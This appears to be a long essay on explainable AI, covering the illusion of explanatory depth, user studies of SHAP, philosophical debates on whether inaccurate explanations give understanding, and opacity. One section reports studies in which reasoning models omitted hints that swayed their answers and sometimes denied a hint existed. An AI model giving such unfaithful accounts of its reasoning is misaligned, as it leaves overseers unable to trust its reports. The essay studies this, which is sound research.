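"Understanding" is only the second level of the taxonomy, but Speith and colleagues treat the whole taxonomy as a way to capture understanding. A teacher and an XAI researcher could therefore agree about everything a manager can do but disagree about how much of it to call understanding. The levels also aren't strictly ordered. For example, a manager might correctly judge that the penalty is unfair without being able to work out anybody's score.

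Buschmeier and colleagues build a simpler scheme from Bloom's taxonomy and research on types of knowledge. They distinguish *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles", with one bottle fewer in each verse. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, while a person with deep comprehension notices that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Making the song start at 77 takes only shallow enabledness, but fixing the grammar takes deep enabledness. In the hiring case, an applicant who knows that retaking the test could help is enabled to some degree, even if they comprehend very little of the system.

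### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe that they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Their basic procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, had five steps:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
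2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

At first, participants tended to claim at least a partial understanding of the mechanism. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain it, and fell further after they tried to answer the question. After reading the expert's explanation, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow but that they now understood the mechanism much better. That final judgement could be another illusion, because it is a self-rating made just after reading an explanation.

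General overconfidence doesn't fully account for these results, because people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons for the difference, all of which could apply to AI:

- People mistake what they can see in front of them for what they can remember. A manager may feel well informed while looking at a chart and recall little of it later.
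- People who can name the parts of a system think they know how the parts work together. The words "gap" and "test result" don't reveal that only the combination matters.
- It is hard to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, whereas somebody who has named a capital city knows they have finished.
- Most people rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom discover what they don't know.

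People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People who can operate a device may therefore report that they understand how it works. A manager who gives a high rating to "I understand how the hiring system works" could be accurately reporting functional understanding, which the researcher then mistakes for a false claim to understand the program.

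In three experiments, Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand even unrelated things. For example, people who had tried to explain how a zipper works said they knew less about how snow forms. The usual account of the illusion of explanatory depth, that explaining something exposes the gaps in what one knows about it, can't fully explain this result. A drop in ratings may partly reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

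### Testing the illusion with XAI users

Receiving an explanation could make the illusion worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a topic to them, as in an online video. Users of XAI methods are in much the same position because they are also given explanations.

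*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to test this. Participants acted as private lenders on a fictional platform and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), used seven features of each request. A table coloured each feature red or blue to show how much it had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. Participants could also invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

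Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. They rated their understanding on a 7-point scale at each stage:

| Stage | Average rating, moderated | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
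| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group showed the classic illusion, since their ratings fell when they tried to explain the model. The online group's ratings barely changed until they saw their test results. Taking the test without feedback didn't lower the ratings in either group. The online group also put in less effort, spending an average of 3.8 minutes with the explanations, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group. Explaining something may correct overconfidence only if people try hard enough to notice where they get stuck.

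Participants were right to lower them in the end. The moderated group correctly answered an average of 2.85 out of eight questions about what the model would predict, and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have produced about 1.9 correct answers. All six participants who thought aloud as they worked realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. One concluded from a few cases that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, although another feature had also played a part in those cases. A manager would make the same kind of mistake by reading −8 and −8 as two separate penalties.

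The study provides good evidence that SHAP users overrate their understanding, but it doesn't show that SHAP caused this. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanations. Their rating then rose by 0.42, but by then they had also spent more time with the loans. Nobody took the prediction test before seeing the explanations, so we can't tell whether their actual understanding rose by more or less than their rating.

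The illusion may be weaker for AI than for people. Romain Cadario and colleagues (2021) asked participants to explain how either a doctor or an AI system checks a skin blemish for signs of cancer. Explaining the doctor's process reduced participants' sense of understanding more than explaining the AI system's did. Perhaps people assume that a doctor thinks much as they do but don't expect to understand an AI system.

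Conversational AI could make the problem worse in another way. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get. This prediction is plausible, but it is not yet a finding about users of XAI.

### When do people say that somebody else understands?

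Psychologists have also studied when people say that others "understand" something rather than "know" it. *Depth and Deference* (2016), by Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo, reports four experiments on this question. When a person had very little explanatory information, participants were more reluctant to say that the person understood something than that the person knew it. This reluctance was associated with less willingness to defer to the person as an expert. The researchers concluded that people use the word "understand" partly to show who is worth listening to.

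In a later paper, the same researchers tested Kvanvig's and Grimm's opposing views on whether people can gain understanding by luck. Luck made little difference to whether participants said that someone knew or understood something. This result supports Grimm's view that knowledge and understanding go together, but it also fits Kvanvig's view that people can gain understanding by luck. It can't settle what understanding is, because ordinary speakers might be wrong or might use the word loosely.

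These findings matter for the hiring company because saying that the manager understands the system may encourage colleagues to defer to the manager's judgement. That deference is misplaced if the manager has only learned to repeat what the charts show.

### Do different measures agree?

Studies of XAI mostly use four kinds of measure. All four could be called measures of understanding, but a person can do well on any of them for reasons other than understanding.

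| Measure | What a researcher might ask the manager | How a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the scores? | The manager has never tried to explain one |
| Satisfaction | How satisfying was the explanation? | The explanation is simple, impressive and false |
| Predicting the output | What would this applicant score? | The manager studies the explanations for the test but ignores them at work |
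| Performance on the real task | Whom should we interview? | The manager accepts every score, and the system is usually right |

Even in ordinary reading, people's ratings of how well they understood a text agree only weakly with their test results. John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko (2007) put the typical correlation between the two at about 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Readers judge themselves more accurately if they first wait a while and then summarise the text, probably because by then they have to rely on their situation model instead of the wording.

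Satisfaction and trust can be worse measures of understanding. Jargon can make an explanation more satisfying to laypeople even when they find it harder to understand. In an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when shown misleading explanations as when shown ones that revealed the bias. The drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues showed that people can be more satisfied with an explanation without learning more from it.

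Asking people to predict a system's outputs avoids relying on their self-assessments, but it is still a proxy task, an easier substitute for what people would actually do with the system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well such a task predicts behaviour on the real one. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people saw how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain percentage. In the other, 102 different people made that judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

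The AI's explanations either showed four photographs of meals it had identified as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Participants who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding for oneself** | | |
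| Participants who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the first experiment, which used a proxy task, people preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, and both explanations worked equally well. When people made their own decisions, they preferred the list of ingredients but were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with it. A researcher would have missed this by running only the first experiment or by relying on people's self-rated understanding, which was about the same for both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task forces people to think about the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can save effort by accepting the AI's advice.

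Performance on the real task also needs careful interpretation. People without the AI were right 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than guessing. Those with advice but no explanation were right 68% of the time, and those with both were right 74% of the time. The AI was right on 75% of the meals, so a participant who always agreed with it, without reading any explanations, would have done slightly better than the average participant who had them. The results for the questions the AI got wrong are more informative, because nobody could answer those correctly by copying it.

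The way researchers observe people can also change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real decisions, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, but with so few participants, the result could also be due to chance.

The experiments used a simulated AI and a task that few people care about, so we shouldn't assume that every proxy task fails this way. But their main lesson has held up. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, criticizes researchers for still testing explanations against every criterion they can think of without tying any of them to a task. It also says that people who rely on SHAP often misunderstand it.

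Researchers have recently paid more attention to metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to decide whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. One group had no help, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance, especially when the AI was confident or the participant was unsure.

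Explanations also made people more likely to correct a mistaken first impression, even when the AI had made the same mistake. Genc and colleagues had predicted this. Somebody who sees a poor reason for an answer may start to doubt the answer, even if it is their own. If so, explanations can improve decisions by changing how people judge their own reasoning as well as the AI's. But better decisions don't show that participants understood the model. An explanation could have helped somebody by drawing their attention to an important phrase in the report, without teaching them anything about how the AI worked.

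People may also misjudge how well they perform when using AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and let them use an AI system. These participants scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately, so researchers can't assume that experts' self-ratings are trustworthy.

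## Can an inaccurate explanation give real understanding?

People can learn an explanation thoroughly and answer questions about it correctly even if it is partly false. Explanations in XAI are often partly false, because a surrogate simplifies the model it imitates. Whether people who learn such an explanation understand the model depends on whether understanding has to be true, a requirement philosophers call *factivity*. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that a house burned down if it is still standing.

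Most philosophers think that understanding-why is factive too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who believes that an arsonist burned down their house, when the real cause was faulty wiring. This person doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez replies with the case of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

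### Three views of factivity

On the strict view, understanding consists entirely of true beliefs. In *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, Ross (2021) defends a version on which people can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about it, but those beliefs contribute nothing to their understanding. A stricter version would require all of a person's beliefs about the subject to be true. In *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, Carter and Gordon (2016) reject that version because it implies that an expert who is wrong about one minor detail does not understand the subject at all.

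Carter and Gordon prefer a moderate view, on which understanding requires only that a person's central beliefs be true. If a hiring manager knows the scoring rule but thinks the interview threshold is 58 instead of 60, that false belief is surely peripheral, because every applicant scores either 62 or 46 and gets the same result with either threshold. But Carter and Gordon leave open how to tell central beliefs from peripheral ones in general.

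Catherine Elgin rejects both views and argues that even a central falsehood can give understanding if it is "true enough" for the purpose. She calls such claims *felicitous falsehoods*. One of her examples is an eight-year-old who believes humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that wasn't an ape, but the child still seems to understand evolution better than someone who thinks humans descended from butterflies.

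Scientists also use felicitous falsehoods, sometimes to make an effect easier to see and not only because the truth is too complicated for them. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) describes biologists who treat a population as infinite when they study how genes spread. Chance affects which genes become common in a finite population, and assuming an infinite one removes its effects, so the biologists can see what the other factors do. A completely accurate description would include the effects of chance and obscure those of the other factors.

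Ross accepts that falsehoods can be useful but thinks they help only by leading people to truths. Suppose a man from Espoo, a city next to Helsinki, tells a bartender in London that he is from Helsinki. The bartender correctly concludes that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters, and might have learned less if the man had said Espoo. Similarly, a child who hears that humans descended from apes will probably conclude, correctly, that humans have non-human ancestors.

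Two comparisons support this diagnosis. In the first, two children share the false belief that humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The child who believes in gradual change understands evolution better. In the second, two children share all the relevant true beliefs, and one of them also comes to believe that humans descended from apes but infers nothing else from it. It is hard to see how that child's understanding has improved.

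The second comparison seems right about the children, but it doesn't settle the argument about science. *Non-factive Understanding* (2019) argues that the physics of gases supports the view that even radical departures from the truth are compatible with understanding. But Ross accepts that somebody may have needed a falsehood to reach their understanding, and Elgin requires that a false model support useful conclusions about the real thing. So both would ask whether people can learn truths from a surrogate, and they disagree mainly about whether the surrogate then counts as part of those people's understanding.

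### The charge of rationalization

Critics say that post-hoc methods only rationalize, giving plausible reasons for an output that may not be the reasons it depended on. Rudin (2018) says in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. Afroogh and colleagues give much the same reason. Rudin adds that if an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, so people who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust any of them.

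Even a surrogate that matches a model's outputs well could use different features to produce them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in Rudin's data, so COMPAS could have produced similar predictions from those two features without using race directly. Rudin therefore regards ProPublica's model as a summary of a trend in the predictions rather than an explanation of them.

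An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the pixels that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other marks the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look almost the same, so the husky map doesn't show why the model would choose "husky" over "flute", but a person who saw only that map might think it explained the correct answer.

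Boris Babic and colleagues say that post-hoc methods in healthcare give people only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. According to Knoks and Raleigh's *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Babic and colleagues want regulators to require reliable performance instead of explanations.

These arguments show that post-hoc explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete. To conclude that nobody can gain real understanding from them, the critics also need to assume that inaccuracy prevents understanding. The philosopher Will Fleisher rejects that assumption because scientists learn a lot from inaccurate models.

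### The reply from idealization

An *idealization* is a deliberate distortion in a scientific model. The standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they didn't interact. Real molecules do, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to how the gas behaves. On Michael Strevens's account, an idealization is legitimate when it distorts only things that don't make a difference to what we want to explain. The idealization can even improve the explanation by showing that those things don't matter.

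Fleisher argues that LIME works much like the idealized models scientists use. It replaces a complicated model with a simple one, shows which features made a difference and which didn't, and focuses on the pattern that matters for one decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a high level of debt counted most, without following millions of calculations. Fleisher concludes that if idealized models can give scientists understanding, nothing in principle prevents XAI methods from doing the same for their users.

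But some idealizations fail. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which road emissions spread only 5 kilometres, while farm emissions travelled much further. This simplified the calculation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the distortion. According to Sullivan, Fleisher has shown that feature attribution methods are meant to idealize in the way Strevens describes, but not that they succeed.

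Physicists can also check where the gas law stops working. A more accurate equation, with N the number of molecules and k another constant, is

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The terms after the 1 account for interactions between molecules. When the gas spreads out, V grows and these terms shrink towards zero, which leaves the ideal gas law. At high pressure the terms become important, and physicists know they need a better equation than the ideal gas law.

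Users of XAI rarely have anything like this. Knoks and Raleigh point out that scientists who simplify a physical process choose what to leave out, and so have a reasonable idea of when the omission might matter. Nobody knows how a deep neural network turns its input into an output, so nobody knows in what respects a surrogate simplifies it. Páez quotes a similar warning from Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues that a surrogate will be incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst unless users know where it is reliable and "where it breaks down".

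XAI researchers have one advantage over many scientists because they can run the opaque model on new cases whenever they like. This can expose a surrogate's mistakes, but when the model has many features, they can test only a small fraction of possible cases. Knoks and Raleigh therefore agree with Fleisher on the principle but take the critics' practical worry seriously.

That conclusion seems right, and much of Rudin's advice still holds. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. When such a model is available, there is little reason to rely on an explanation that might be wrong in cases we haven't identified.

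### What does someone who learned the surrogate understand?

Suppose somebody reads the SHAP chart for the rejected applicant as two separate penalties. They have in effect learned a surrogate with this rule:

score = 62 − 8 (if there is an employment gap) − 8 (if the test result is low)

The last column of the table uses the same invented figures as before, in which 10% of applicants have a gap, 40% have a low test result, and the two are unrelated.

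| Applicant | Real score | Surrogate's score | Real decision | Surrogate's decision | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 62 | 62 | Interview | Interview | 54% |
| Gap only | 62 | 54 | Interview | Rejection | 6% |
| Low test result only | 62 | 54 | Interview | Rejection | 36% |
| Both features | 46 | 46 | Rejection | Rejection | 4% |

The surrogate gives our applicant the correct score of 46 but is wrong about 42% of all applicants. But overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a surrogate explains a rejection. A surrogate that gave everyone 62 would be right about 96% of applicants but useless to those the company rejects.

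Sullivan proposes more specific tests, adapted from Strevens. The *map* test requires the surrogate and the original model to give the same output for every input. The additive surrogate fails because it is wrong about applicants with only one of the features. The *elimination* test removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant from the original model's input and checks that the output stays the same. The surrogate passes because the original model's score doesn't change when we remove eye colour or a phone number. So the surrogate has the right features but combines them wrongly, which only the map test detects. Sullivan suggests that a good idealization may have to pass both tests.

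The applicant who learned the surrogate is right that the gap and the low test result led to the score, that eye colour didn't, and that the score would have been 62 with neither of them. They also know that improving either one would raise their score. But they think a good test result would have left them with 54 and still rejected, when it would have raised the score to 62 and got them an interview. Since they can't undo the gap, they may decide there is no point in retaking the test.

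On Ross's view, the applicant's true beliefs give them some understanding of the decision, and the false belief in separate penalties adds none. Ross also suspects that a false belief reduces understanding only when it keeps somebody from believing a truth. Here, the belief in separate penalties does keep the applicant from realizing that improving one feature would be enough.

On the moderate view, whether the applicant understands depends on which of their beliefs are central. The central beliefs are true if the question is which features lowered the score, but one is false if the question is what would have got the applicant an interview. Carter and Gordon mention Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal to let practical purposes determine which beliefs are central, which fits this case well. Elgin's standard gives much the same result, since the surrogate is true enough for someone who wants to know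 which features mattered, but not for someone deciding whether to retake the test.

So on all three views, the applicant understands something, but not how the two features work together. In this case, the explanation's purpose matters more than which theory of factivity we accept. If the company had set its threshold at 50, the surrogate would have predicted every interview decision correctly, although two of its four scores would still be wrong. Those errors would not matter to someone who cared only about who got an interview.

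### Warning people where an explanation fails

Elgin says that using a model correctly requires understanding which inferences it supports and which it blocks. Carter and Gordon make a related point about false theories. A student can understand Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes around the earth, only if they believe the theory is false. The student then holds the true belief that *according to Ptolemy* the sun goes around the earth.

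In the same way, a manager who knows that the additive rule is only a surrogate can correctly believe that a gap lowers the surrogate's score by 8 points. This protects the manager from one mistake but doesn't show how a gap really affects the score. A general warning such as "this explanation is approximate" doesn't help much, because the manager still wouldn't know which scores to doubt. It would be more useful to say that the two penalties give the right score only when an applicant has both features or neither.

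Designers often can't write such a specific warning, because they don't know where their surrogate fails. Sullivan suggests combining several imperfect explanations instead, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. In the hiring case, the SHAP chart and the statement "without the gap, the score would have been 62" would together rule out two separate penalties. But somebody has to decide what to do when explanations conflict, and seeing several at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks the approach may suit engineers who audit a model better than it suits the public.

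A true explanation can also mislead if it serves the wrong purpose. "With a good test result, you would have got an interview" is true and useful advice for the applicant, but it leaves out that the penalty is connected to employment gaps. Sullivan would present such a statement as a recommendation, so that nobody mistakes it for a full account of the decision.

### When a language model states its own reasons

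Language models can write explanations of their own outputs, which seems to make a surrogate unnecessary. Many also produce a *chain of thought*, text that works through a problem before the final answer. This text might be a rationalization, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Páez describes a proposal by Ehsan and colleagues to accept rationalizations from AI because we accept them from people, who make up plausible reasons when they don't know their real ones.

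Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, three small and medium-sized models first answered questions from three standard datasets. The researchers then picked one of the other answer options at random and added a sentence to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switched to B, they examined whether its reasoning was faithful.

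Adding the hint is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Models can change their answers by chance between runs, so a single switch proves little, but many switches towards the hinted answer are good evidence that the hints made a difference.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often didn't mention hints that had influenced their answers. The rate of faithful reasoning was as low as 25% for some types of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's reasoning stated that the question contained no hint, although a hint had affected the answer.

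Which text people read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that a search found words related to the hints in 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A user who reads only the answer will therefore often miss an influence that the reasoning text mentions.

The type of hint can make an even larger difference. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible reason is that a helpful hint points to an answer the model can also reach by ordinary reasoning, so it can justify the answer without mentioning the hint. A test that used only one type of hint would have made the model look almost always or almost never faithful. Developers have since released many newer models, so none of these percentages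 necessarily describes current ones.

*Lie to Me* also mentions a study which found that three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models. That study used only hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user, so its result may not hold for other influences.

### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Counting how often a model mentions a hint can overstate or understate how faithful its stated reasoning is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a model may mention the hint only when it checks its answer at the end, without having relied on it. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an explanation always leaves something out and the steps it does include might still have contributed to the answer.

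Whether the omission matters depends on the question. Suppose the company asks a language model to read applications, and it recommends interviewing our applicant. A recruiter then adds the comment "I would reject this one" and runs the model again. This time it recommends rejection and cites the employment gap and the low test result. Both may have contributed to the rejection, but they were already in the application when the model recommended an interview, so they can't by themselves explain why the recommendation changed. Someone who reads only the stated reasons would not learn that a recruiter's comment can reverse the result.

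The defence of idealization doesn't justify this omission, because Strevens allows a model to ignore or distort only factors that make no difference. Here, the comment made the difference between an interview and a rejection.

Other experiments change the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in an important step, it probably didn't depend on that step. Changing the text can reveal that some of it was irrelevant to the answer, and using hints can reveal that it left out something relevant, but neither method shows how the network produced the answer.

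### Checking stated reasons against a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability offers a more direct check, because researchers can intervene on the network itself and observe how its output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists three common techniques. *Ablation* disables a component, *patching* replaces its activity with activity from another run, and *steering* pushes the activity in a chosen direction.

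In the hiring case, researchers could look for and disable the part of the network that encodes the recruiter's comment. If the model went back to recommending an interview, they would have evidence that the comment had influenced the rejection through that part of the network. They could test the employment gap, which was the reason the model gave, in the same way to find out whether it had affected the recommendation.

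However, a network's parts aren't labelled. Many researchers now think that networks spread *features*, the recognisable things they represent, across many artificial neurons, although an early hope was that each neuron would stand for one feature. To find these features, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break the network's activity into simpler pieces. Depending on the researchers' settings, the same activity may yield a few broad features or many narrow ones. The part that seems to encode the recruiter's comment might be several parts, or might also encode other kinds of negative opinion. Disabling it could then change the recommendation for more than one reason.

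Williams and colleagues question whether there must be one correct way to divide up a network, and suggest judging a description of it by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists similarly study organisms, organs and cells without treating only one of these levels as real. A description of a model's internals can therefore be an idealization too. To check one stated reason, researchers might need only a rough description of the relevant part, as long as disabling that part has a specific effect. A developer who wanted to stop the comment from influencing future recommendations would need to know much more about where that description fails.

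## What does philosophy mean by transparency?

Philosophers of science have mostly approached transparency through its opposite, opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if they don't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know them all. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* describes this as the most cited definition of opacity.

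On this definition, sending the rejected applicant the table of scores could make the hiring system transparent to them without changing the system itself. If the company then retrains the model, the system becomes opaque again to everyone who relied on the table. Whether a system is opaque also depends on what counts as relevant. The table contains everything the applicant needs to decide whether to retake the test, but the developer also wants to know how the model came to penalise the combination of features. Greif notes that there is often no benchmark for relevance, so two people who know the same facts about a system can reasonably disagree about whether it is opaque.

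The word "all" makes Humphreys' definition strict, since a person missing one relevant element counts the same as a person who knows nothing. Claus Beisbart prefers a definition that comes in degrees. He calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists would find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise, as Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) explain in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*. Suppose the scoring rule is in a manual that the hiring manager has never opened. The system is opaque to the manager under Humphreys' definition but hardly opaque under Beisbart's, because the manager could easily look up the rule. Humphreys' definition is more useful for predicting what the manager will do today, and Beisbart's for judging whether the company has made the system hard to understand.

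Opacity is also much older than computers. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people long used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see but whose workings they couldn't, and that much of what happens in our own brains is similarly hidden from us.

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how a machine-learning system works. Its owner may keep it secret. People may lack the technical skill to follow what the owner shows them. Or the model may combine so many quantities at once that its calculations don't correspond to any reasoning that even a skilled person could follow.

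Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A secretive company can publish its rule, and an applicant who can't read code can get help from someone who can, but neither step helps with a model that its own developers don't understand. COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict rearrest, is opaque to defendants partly because its owner treats the calculation as a trade secret, and a better explanation method would not change that policy.

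*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* says that Burrell never defines opacity itself and that only her third source is a variant of Humphreys' notion. The second claim seems right for essential opacity. But Humphreys' basic definition covers all three sources, because it applies regardless of why a person lacks the knowledge. Someone who uses it to show that a system is opaque therefore still has to find out whether the obstacle is secrecy or the mathematics.

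### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what knowledgeable people with full access might still not know. The answer has three parts:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level procedure that turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
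- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Functional transparency requires more than functional understanding. The table of four hiring scores is enough for functional understanding, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm is the decision tree or the one that counts features.

Creel argues that a person can have any of the three forms without the others. Three employees of the hiring company could each have one:

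| Employee | Knows | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who has read the design document | The algorithm: check for a gap and, if there is one, check the test | How the code does this, or what happened to a particular application |
| Programmer who maintains the code | What each piece of code does and where it sends its result | What rule all the pieces add up to, or what happened to a particular application |
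| Technician who has read the log | That the system misread a date on one application | The algorithm or the code |

Suppose the misread date belonged to an applicant with an unbroken career and a low test result. The score should have been 62, but the system recorded a gap that didn't exist and gave 46. The manager couldn't find the mistake by studying the algorithm, because the algorithm is working as designed. In a real example Creel gives from astronomy, balloons carry telescopes to high altitudes, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Nobody could detect this by reading the program.

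Knowing the algorithm doesn't guarantee knowing the code either. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists who used the packages hadn't noticed.

People who work on climate models are in a similar position to the programmer. These models grow as scientists add components for clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and each addition may need a patch that makes the program run but has no basis in theory. People can read each patch and still be unable to say what algorithm the whole program follows. This is the least clear-cut of the three cases, because it is hard to see how someone could fully know how code carries out an algorithm without knowing the algorithm. Creel's examples show that people can know a great deal about the code without knowing the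 algorithm, which is a slightly weaker claim than full independence.

Humphreys suggested in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if we slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that programmers can already inspect the logs afterwards, so speed was never the obstacle. For a long program, checking every step could take more than a lifetime, and even then the checker might not see how the steps work together. Zachary Lipton's more practical standard is whether a person could do all the calculations behind a prediction in a reasonable time. But some predictions are much easier to follow than others. In the decision-tree version of the hiring system, an applicant without a gap meets one question and gets 62, so somebody who traced that path perfectly would learn nothing about the penalty.

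Tracing one path gives a local explanation rather than a global one. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, points out that a similar difference matters for detecting discrimination. Statistics can show that a system treats one group worse than another, but a company can often plausibly defend a single decision.

### When the algorithm is learned

A machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm that developers choose and the learned algorithm that training produces. Creel applies "functional transparency" to both and encourages researchers to say which one they mean. This is good advice, because a company could truthfully say that its algorithm is public after publishing only the training method. The same method might produce a model that scores applicants or one that recognises dogs.

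Functional transparency, Creel's first form, is therefore easy to get for the learning algorithm but often unattainable for the learned one. Suppose the hiring model is a neural network. The developer can read the code, look up every weight and trace one application through the network to its score of 46. The developer still doesn't know how much each artificial neuron contributed, or that the penalty applies only to the combination. Creel concludes that people in this position lack functional transparency, although nobody has hidden anything from them.

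A model may not always have a short rule to find. Humphreys described processes in which so many things interact at once that the interaction is "its own simplest description". The hiring rule fits in one sentence, so patient testing would uncover what the model does with the two features. Researchers don't know in advance whether a large network can also be described in a sentence, or whether any adequate description would be nearly as long as the network itself.

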